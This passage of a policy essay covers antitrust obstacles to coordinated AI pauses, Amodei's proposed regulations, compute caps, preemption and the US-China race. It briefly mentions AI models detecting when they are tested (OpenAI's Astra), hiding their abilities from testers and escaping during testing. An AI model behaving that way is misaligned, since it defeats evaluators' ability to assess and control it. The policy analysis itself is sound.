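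Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, written by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such deals, notes that the form of the agreement matters a great deal. A court would see an agreement to fund safety research together, with each lab setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down.

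Courts sometimes exempt an output limit from the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

The labs could lose under the rule of reason too, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and it argued that competing on price would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that judges would not make exceptions for dangerous products.

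A lab's lawyers would argue that the case was different because the engineers' rule protected their fees, whereas labs that paused training could still compete on price with their existing models. Felstead adds that the dangers of AI are potentially catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction, so a court might be more lenient about pauses that follow a failed safety test. But labs compete mainly by releasing better models, and a pause would suspend that competition. The claim that competition itself has become too dangerous is also very close to the one the Court rejected.

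The prospect of antitrust lawsuits can deter a company from joining an agreement to slow down, even if it expects to win. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials have decided not to. The cases could last for years.

### Three versions of coordinated pausing

Felstead tests the law against a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which he calls the most developed proposal for a pause. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Unlike Anthropic's June statement, the scheme specifies both what starts a pause and what ends it.

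Suppose that Lab A finds its new model can attack a power grid without help, and that Lab B is a month from finishing a similar one. If A voluntarily stops and says so, B decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to stop too. The legal risk is low because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, but B may well carry on.

Labs would have to word even a conditional promise to slow carefully to limit their antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had described on a public call with investors how the company would stop a price war if its rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. If a lab announced exactly when it would slow and what it wanted from each rival in return, its promise would be more credible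 but possibly also carry more legal risk.

In the contractual version, A and B sign an agreement in advance that requires B to stop when A's model fails. This is much more likely to work, but it also gives a plaintiff a document in which competitors promise to withhold products from the market. Felstead thinks a court could find the agreement illegal per se. The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notices to rivals and penalties for cheating, also prove that an agreement exists.

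In Alaga and Schuett's third design, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. This also provides the judge that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals lack. Felstead finds the design easier to defend under antitrust law, but one lab's failed test still keeps another lab's product off the market. Separate contracts don't guarantee legal protection either, because courts have found conspiracies between competitors who dealt only with a common partner but knew the others were doing the same.

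The auditor could lower the risk by stopping B only if B's own model failed, which is closer to ordinary product certification. If the two models are alike, B's should fail too, and the main loss would be the weeks B spent developing it before the test.

### Making an agreement lawful

The least drastic remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, which share federal antitrust enforcement. They have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants them to explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. Labs can also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials state whether they currently intend to challenge it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes both routes, along with a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks.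 That statement covered technical details of threats, so it is little help with an agreement about when to train or release a model. No guidance stops private plaintiffs or states from suing.

Officials seem open to talks about safety but unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argued that the law already allows genuine work on safety and that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

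Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors that help provide for the national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement in good faith gain a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

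That agreement was meant to get more goods to the people who needed them. An AI pause would hold goods back, so using section 708 for one would stretch a law designed for production. The law's definition of national defence does include protecting critical infrastructure, which could cover protection from models that break into computer systems. An agreement under section 708 would also involve government officials, and labs could use it only if the president wanted a slowdown.

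Congress could settle the matter by requiring every lab to stop at a given threshold, since obeying a statute would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. A narrower bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill has been added to the annual defence bill. It would not cover agreements to slow down, which are the hardest case. An existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives only partial protection, and it was written for joint research rather than agreements to do less.

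An American exemption would not protect the labs abroad. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that EU competition law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, and that Europe has no equivalent body to ask for a waiver.

### Starting without an exemption

Amodei asked for government help with coordination, through mediation or antitrust waivers. Altman replied in a post two days later, on 14 September, that labs could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. He said OpenAI was now writing safety cases, documents that argue why a project is safe enough, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly. He wrote that older safety policies had concentrated on the release of finished models (post reported in Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

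He is right about steps that a company takes alone, and probably about much joint safety research. By mid-September, OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said those talks needed no waiver. The talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown. OpenAI was less sure about slowing down together, and asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to Wired reporting relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*.

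OpenAI's November plan falls on the doubtful side of that line. Each lab can publish perplexity scores and choose its own limit, but a mutual promise not to train past a common score would be an agreement between competitors about what they will build. Altman has linked the idea to the White House accord of 29 September. In that accord the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other".

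His approval would not protect them in court. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

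## Limits set by one government on its own labs

An act of Congress that requires labs to slow down can protect them from antitrust law, but a president's approval of an agreement between them can't. Under such an act, antitrust would matter only if the labs privately agreed to do more than it required.

A law also binds labs that would never have signed an agreement. Customers and job candidates are unlikely to punish every racing lab severely enough to make it stop, but a government could. The fines in current law are far too small to do that. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes frontier labs publish their safety practices, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The power to stop training runs would deter labs much more.

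A government that limits only its own labs leaves labs abroad free to train whatever they like. It can set conditions for any model sold in its own market, but it has no authority over a training run in another country. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could still regulate alone without losing its lead.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would cover companies at or near the frontier and exempt smaller ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

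His first principle, risk assessment, would require labs to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents, sharing the sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. These rules would cover the months when a lab has a powerful model that the public hasn't seen. But thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a report that an unwilling lab couldn't game. Anthropic itself wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he takes this as a sign that it will write one document to comply with the law and use another "for real".

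The next measure is compulsory testing and auditing, in which government agencies, or private testers they license, would look for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions. In *AI*, the blogger Parekh (2026) observes that this blocking power and the fifth principle together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run even if no disaster was imminent.

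Who chooses and pays the testers could matter as much as what they test. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists had auditors randomly assigned to some factories, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. A regulator could assign AI testers in the same way, but it would still have to deal with models that detect when they are being tested, as OpenAI's Astra often did.

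The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier lab. A law could force labs to grant the full access they promised but have partly held back, and it could punish evaluators who leaked secrets. Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. That system has failed seriously, for example at Wells Fargo, where staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission while examiners were stationed at the bank. The examiners' agency found in a 2017 review that it had known since 2010 about 700 whistleblower complaints and had not followed them up properly. Evaluators inside a lab will achieve little if the regulator doesn't act on what they report.

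### The legal waiting period

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts that AI will help build AI, but wants people to stay involved. A lab could not use a significantly more capable model to advance the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would have a narrow exemption. UA.News reports that he compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. The wait would also give researchers time to study a new model before it influenced the next one. Anthropic's own version of the wait is 14 days.

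Suppose a lab takes 90 days to build each generation of models and can't start work on one without the previous model. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 180. In a year, the lab would complete about four generations with no wait, 3.5 with the 14-day wait and two with the 90-day wait.

In practice, staff would carry on with the older model. If research with the older model goes at a fraction s of the speed it would reach with the new one, a wait of w days still produces s × w days' worth of progress. The cycle then takes

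90 + w × (1 − s) days

provided that the older model can't finish the whole job during the wait.

| Research speed with the older model | Cycle with a 14-day wait | Cycle with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 days | 180 days |
| Half | 97 days | 135 days |
| 80% | 93 days | 108 days |

The bottom row is probably closest to the present, because people still direct the research and a shortage of chips slows it whichever model they use. A 90-day wait would then reduce the number of generations per year by about a sixth.

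The wait would have more effect if development sped up. If a generation took 10 days and depended wholly on the previous one, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 100 days, ten times as long instead of twice. This suits Amodei's purpose, since the rule would burden labs little now but restrain a runaway acceleration. The 90-day wait also changes Häggström's calculation for six generations of Claude. If the lab made no progress while it waited, the waits would total 540 days, or about a year and a half, compared with 84 days under Anthropic's rule.

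But an older model might be good enough to build several successors during one wait. If it worked at half the new model's speed, it would need 20 days to build a successor that the new model could build in 10. After 90 days, the lab could have four models newer than the one it was waiting to use, none of them ever used for research. The wait limits how quickly a lab's research tools improve, but not how many models it can train in the meantime.

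A lab could also exploit the rule's definitions. If "significantly more capable" meant an improvement of at least 10%, five successive 9% improvements would produce a 54% gain without triggering a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait. They would also have to stop labs from using half-trained versions for research before the wait began. The safety exemption is harder to police because the same work can improve both safety and capability. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, which then made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

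If a lab sold its new model during the wait, its competitors could use the model for their own research while the lab could not. A law could forbid other American labs from doing this, but the ban would be much harder to enforce against customers abroad.

### Compute caps and capability thresholds in law

Under the fifth principle, a law would control the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei suggested in September that it could either limit the compute that labs spend on capabilities research or block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer, while a compute cap only slows it down. He proposes that a qualified agency such as CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest values himself. Parekh notes that the choice also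 matters to investors, since a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips.

Governments have already written compute thresholds into law, but these give developers that cross them extra duties and do not stop them from training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. California's SB 1047 would also have imposed duties based on a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

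A real cap would give labs a strong reason to mislabel their work. A lab could describe a capabilities experiment as safety research, or collect training data from chips it counted as serving customers. It might also move experiments to a foreign subsidiary. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but they need much closer access to see what the chips are doing.

Unlike a compute cap, a capability threshold doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. To block a training run in advance, regulators would have to predict the model's capabilities from smaller models, and important abilities have appeared without warning. If they waited for the finished model, someone could steal it or it could escape during testing. Labs would also have a reason to test weakly, for example by giving the model few tools or little time. A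 lab could also train separate models for biology and programming, each below the threshold, and use them together. Existing tests do rank models, so Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, went too far when he argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. But those tests aren't precise enough for a legal threshold.

The two versions have different weaknesses, so they could work together. A compute cap would restrict even a model that hides its abilities from testers, because the model still needs compute. A lab that finds a far more efficient algorithm could stay under the cap, but its models would still reach the capability threshold. Congress could therefore adopt Amodei's thresholds and add a generous compute cap as a backstop.

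### Who gains and loses at home

A rule that binds all American labs removes most of the disadvantage a lab faces when it holds back alone, at least against its American rivals. Careful labs benefit most, since they would have adopted many of the safeguards anyway and their rivals must now adopt them too. If the rule is easy to evade, however, only honest labs will comply, and a careful lab could end up worse off than it would be with no law.

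The waiting period could favour either leaders or followers, depending on how Congress words it. Suppose the leader finishes a model 60 days before its nearest rival finishes an equally good one. If each lab must wait 90 days after any large improvement on its own last model, both wait and the gap remains 60 days. Anthropic's voluntary rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If the law did the same, the rival's model would be exempt because it only matched the leader's. The rival could start using its model for research 60 days after the leader finished, a month before the leader could use its own. Labs would then gain less by finishing first and might hurry less.

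A government could cap the compute that each lab uses for capabilities research at a fixed number of chips or at a percentage of the lab's chips. Suppose that one lab has a million chips and another has 200,000. A cap of 50,000 chips per lab would let the smaller lab do as much of this research as the larger one. A cap of 5% would allow the larger lab 50,000 chips and the smaller lab only 10,000, so the larger lab would keep its fivefold advantage.

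Regulation can also benefit a large company by burdening its competitors, even if the company has to obey the same rules. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. A law that costs every lab $300 million a year would take 0.5% of sales from a lab that sells $60 billion of AI services and 30% from one that sells $1 billion. The larger lab benefits if it gains more than $300 million in profit from customers the smaller one loses. Costs that grow with a lab's work don't have this effect. A rule that required monitoring like OpenAI's, for example, would add about the same percentage to a small lab's compute as to a large one's.

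Companies may legally lobby together for government limits on their industry. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused large mine operators and the miners' union of trying to drive small mines out of business, partly by asking the government for a higher minimum wage. The large mines were more mechanised, so higher wages hurt them less. The Supreme Court held that joint lobbying of officials does not violate antitrust law, even if its aim is to eliminate competition. AI labs that couldn't agree on a limit among themselves without risking an antitrust violation could therefore ask Congress to impose it.

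Evidence from other industries suggests that regulation hurts small firms and newcomers. The economist Stephen Ryan found in 2012 that the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act made entering the cement industry much more expensive. The amendments cost the cement market at least $810 million in lost benefits, while existing producers gained from the reduced competition. After the EU began enforcing its privacy law in 2018, websites were more likely to drop small technology suppliers than large ones, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17% within a week, according to Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. Most of that increase had disappeared by the end of the year, but concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers. These cases don't show how large the effect would be in AI. A newcomer to the frontier already needs billions of dollars for chips, so compliance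 may add relatively little to the cost of entry.

Amodei's exemption for smaller companies would protect new entrants at first, but they would face all the rules just as they began to threaten the leaders. In France, where many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, an unusual number of firms stop at 49. An AI company might likewise stay just behind the frontier to avoid the rules. Congress could phase in the duties, or pay for testing with public funds, so that the cost depended less on a lab's size.

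Open-weight developers would have the most trouble with capability thresholds, because they can't guarantee safeguards on a model that anyone can modify. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* notes that people can already download a leading Chinese model with its safeguards removed. A threshold that required safeguards against misuse would therefore, in effect, ban developers from publishing the weights of any model above it. Regulators would also have to apply the waiting period to publication, since a developer can't stop others from using published weights for research.

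Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the freedom to build with AI should not belong to "a handful of companies" and that open models prevent this. Nvidia sells the chips that run those models, so it stands to profit from their spread. Huang is right that capability thresholds would give closed labs an advantage, but his call for "appropriate safeguards" on open models leaves the same technical problem unsolved.

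### Other designs for a national limit

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers Congress a choice of measures based mainly on how labs use their compute. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on external inference (running existing models for customers). A longer-lasting version would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research done transparently, leaving 5% for everything else.

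These minimums would slow research while making AI cheaper or more widely available, because labs would have to find customers to use their chips. They would also favour labs that already have many customers. A new lab with a promising model and few users might have to give its services away to reach 70%. thezvi is most interested in another of the project's options, requiring labs to submit safety cases, though he expects it to be harder to implement.

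A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site objects that US agencies have only the powers statutes give them, and that no statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. An agency that tried to impose one of these plans under existing law would probably face a long court case. The objection also applies to Amodei's proposals, which is one reason he addressed them to legislators.

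The Institute for Progress proposes slowing only particular kinds of work, and only if they prove dangerous. The government would first set thresholds by specifying which uses of AI in AI research are likely to pose severe risks. It would then give any lab that crossed one incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan argue that this need not slow innovation as a whole, since the same people and chips could speed up work in other fields.

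The institute has not set the thresholds or decided what the incentives would be. Unlike a prohibition, a tax on risky research would let a rich lab pay and continue. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, provides useful tests for any design. Among other things, a design should not put cautious labs at a disadvantage or create a regulatory system that concentrates power in a few companies. Amodei's plan does well on the first test if regulators enforce it evenly. How well it does on the second depends on details he hasn't supplied, especially what the safeguards cost and who may publish weights.

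### Whether federal law should override the states

Supporters of a national law have been most divided over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reports that Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because it offered no national policy in return. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but the states kept passing them.

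Newer proposals combine federal rules with limits on state AI laws. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed that labs disclose their safety practices and that Congress bar several types of state AI law for three years. In June 2026, one frontier developer proposed what it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under this plan, Congress would copy recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then prevent states from going further.

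A single federal standard would be cheaper to follow, which would help small developers most because they can't afford lawyers for 50 sets of state rules. But preempting state laws would fix the level of protection at whatever Congress could agree on. AI may change a great deal before Congress acts again, and states can usually legislate faster. thezvi would therefore let federal law override states on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier safety.

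Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November essay that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to be stricter in most areas. He wrote that companies that obey it should still be open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care. But a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, would have overridden state laws. UA.News reports that one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it. The next draft will be better evidence of Anthropic's position than the essay.

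### Where legislation stands

No US law yet limits how fast a lab may develop AI. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had circulated several bills and drafts, some bipartisan, but had not agreed on the main ideas or on preempting state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own systems. None of these directly limits the pace of development, though a strict safety standard could have that effect. Sanders and Casar still want to ban superintelligence. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing that blog posts are nice but "laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

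Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, they will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them, and several already favour action on AI. The larger obstacle is President Trump, who opposes binding rules. Overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would have to win over at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

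Wiblin expects more success with narrower measures that both parties like, such as protection for whistleblowers and stronger export controls. Congress could also attach provisions to bills it must pass anyway. He also suggests that Congress could forbid labs to train more powerful models until they had secured their existing weights against Chinese theft. This would slow the labs more than it seems, because any lab with inadequate security would have to stop training until it met the standard. Legislators who would never vote to limit the pace of AI development might vote for such a rule.

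## Global limits and the competition between countries

An American law would not bind Chinese labs, so anyone proposing one has to explain how it would affect the US lead. The effect depends on which labs stop, since stopping can do a lot of harm to one lab but little to its country.

Suppose the top US lab is one month ahead of the next US lab and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. Every lab makes a month's progress each month unless it stops, and any stop lasts six months.

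| Who stops | Top US lab against the second US lab | US lead over China afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 month ahead | 9 months |
| The top US lab alone | 5 months behind | 8 months |
| Every US lab, under US law | 1 month ahead | 3 months |
| Every US and Chinese lab | 1 month ahead | 9 months |
| Every US lab, while China secretly continues | 1 month ahead | 3 months |

If the top US lab stops alone, the country loses only the month that the second lab needs to catch up. If a law stops every US lab, no lab loses its place at home, but the country loses six months. A chief executive worried about a domestic rival therefore has a reason to prefer the law, while a president concerned about China has a reason to prefer that one lab slow down alone.

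If only the US stopped AI development, a nine-month stop would use up its whole lead over China, and a one-year stop would leave China three months ahead. Working at half speed for six months would reduce the US lead by three months, compared with six for a full stop of the same length.

### What Chinese labs learn from American ones

Contrary to the illustration's assumption, Chinese labs would probably advance more slowly if American labs stood still, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price, and adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work.

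The leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Their measured lead is only six or seven months. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation alone shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which would account for the whole difference. These estimates are rough, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for unreleased models.

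If Chinese labs advanced at half speed during a US-only stop, they would cut the American lead from nine months to six after six months, rather than to three as they would at full speed. They would need 18 months to catch up. But they would not slow down at once, because they could still learn from American models well ahead of their own. This help would shrink as they approached the frontier.

The AI Futures Project defends national limits on the grounds that slowing American labs would leave Chinese labs with weaker models to copy and fewer secrets worth stealing. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American labs' compute or methods would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If a rule delayed only the release of models, ChinaTalk expects that the true gap between American and Chinese labs would hold or even widen, because American labs would keep improving their models internally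 while Chinese labs had less to copy.

American labs are trying to stop Chinese labs from copying their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic has early evidence that this and other defences cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. It still expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a lab can't easily hide what a coding model does, because many of its actions run on the customer's own computer. If the defences hold, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but a US slowdown will then slow them less, because they will already be getting less from American models.

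Theft could erase the lead much faster. If China stole the top lab's weights on the first day of a six-month US pause and then worked at its normal speed, it would be six months ahead when the pause ended. If the American labs had kept working, the two countries would be roughly level. Labs therefore need better security before a slowdown than they would if they kept working.

### Countries that use AI better

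A country can lead in building AI models but trail in using them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) divides the competition into compute, models and applications. On this account, the United States is well ahead in compute and models, but China is strong in manufacturing and could put AI into robots, drones and weapons sooner. China plans, in this view, to spend about ten years catching up in chips, stay within a year or two of the United States in models, and get more out of the models it has.

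A limit on frontier development would not stop China from carrying out its plan to install existing AI in its factories while American labs waited. But American companies could also install existing AI, and a limit on research would free chips for this. The blog concludes that AI safety rules would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain, but the rules it discusses are much milder than a six-month stop.

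Some of China's supposed advantages matter less than they seem to. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that it lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful compute. Many of its AI researchers also stay abroad. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. A pause of a few months would not end China's chip shortage or cause these researchers to leave.

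### Amodei's ladder of agreements

In September, Amodei ranked four levels of agreement that the United States might reach with China and other rivals, from most to least feasible. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes all four. The table adds how each would probably affect a country's lead and what a government would have to check.

| Agreement | Effect on the leading country's position | What a rival would have to check |
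|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost none | Hidden weapons programmes |
| Testing for dangers before release | Small, since labs can keep using new models internally | Tests of each released model |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Possibly large, if the leader was about to pull away | How labs use AI in their own research |
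| Full pacing or a pause | None if everyone complies | Chips, training runs and research |

The first level has a partial precedent in the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, described in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Neither government wanted to hand those decisions to a machine, so both gave up little by agreeing. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be easy to sign for the same reason, but very hard to verify because a small laboratory can develop such weapons.

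Amodei defends the speed limit by arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". Whether he is right depends on whether the US lead under the limit is compared with today's lead or with the lead the US would have without a limit. Suppose that the US is now ahead of China by nine months of progress at today's rate. Full automation would let American labs make ten months of such progress every month, but an agreement holds them to three. China has not yet automated its research and continues at today's rate. After six months, the US lead would be 21 months with the limit and 63 without it.

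Amodei can say that the United States would still be much further ahead than it is now. Someone who wants the country to reach overwhelming superiority first would say that the agreement had taken away two-thirds of the lead it would otherwise have had. The limit in this example would also not slow China until its own labs became fast enough to reach it.

If both countries had automated their research, the limit would give lab staff and officials in the leading country more time to notice that the other was catching up, and to respond. A follower could cover a nine-month gap in less than a month at ten times today's speed, but would need three months at three times today's speed.

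Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other. A country with enough missiles to retaliate gains little from having more. In AI, nobody knows whether a modest lead would be decisive, so the leader may be reluctant to stop extending it. The missile treaties also gave the two sides roughly equal limits, whereas limiting both countries to the same speed in AI would preserve the gap that existed at signing.

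### Why Amodei also wants export controls

Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China and stronger protection against theft, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only as much as that lead allows.

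ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of how compute affects the lead. If 16 times as much compute produces a 13-month lead, and each doubling adds the same amount, then each doubling adds 3.25 months. A law that halved American labs' research compute would eventually shorten their lead over China by about that much, and chip controls that halved China's compute would restore it. In principle, then, the United States could slow its own labs and keep the same lead by tightening the controls, without an agreement with China.

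US export controls on chips matter because Chinese labs still depend on foreign hardware, the subject of 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The controls take time to work because labs keep the chips they already have, and Chinese companies get around them by smuggling chips or renting compute abroad. In the long run, the controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would reduce US leverage.

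Fist and colleagues also argue that a larger lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But leverage helps only if a country is willing to trade some of it. In November, Amodei wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". China would then benefit from a safer world but get no relief from the controls that hold it back.

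*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei overlooks the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another and provoke a response in kind. It argues that he makes an arms race more likely by stressing hostility to China. China's reaction provides some evidence for this. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI through technological barriers. But US chip controls date from 2022, and China would probably distrust an American proposal even without new controls.

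In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that a harder obstacle is Beijing's unwillingness to accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A freeze would do that, since a country that was nine months behind when the freeze began would still be nine months behind when it ended. A ceiling on capability would be more attractive to China, because if it were set at the level American labs had already reached, Chinese labs could catch up in nine months.

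The terms most likely to bring China into an agreement are those that Washington would like least. Salib proposes that the United States be prepared to threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to a mutual slowdown. The threat could fail, since China can also withhold goods. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Shipments fell enough that the White House was still negotiating over them in September 2026.

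### President Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei proposed one. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told journalists in Ireland on 13 September that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that the government could add some guardrails but named none, and he accused "negative forces" of warning about things that he said would not happen.

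Trump soon gave other reasons, writing on his social network that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that further guardrails could make the country lose its lead, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that he called the executives' fears "a hoax", asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them, and said the only safeguard needed was a strong and smart president.

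After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington two weeks later, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the US lead at a year or more, perhaps 18 months. That is well above most outside estimates, and a lead that long weakens his argument against slowing down. With a 12-month lead, the United States could stop for six months and still be six months ahead, even if Chinese labs carried on at full speed. His former AI adviser David Sacks has a better reason to resist. He thinks the lead is only six to nine months, so "every month counts".

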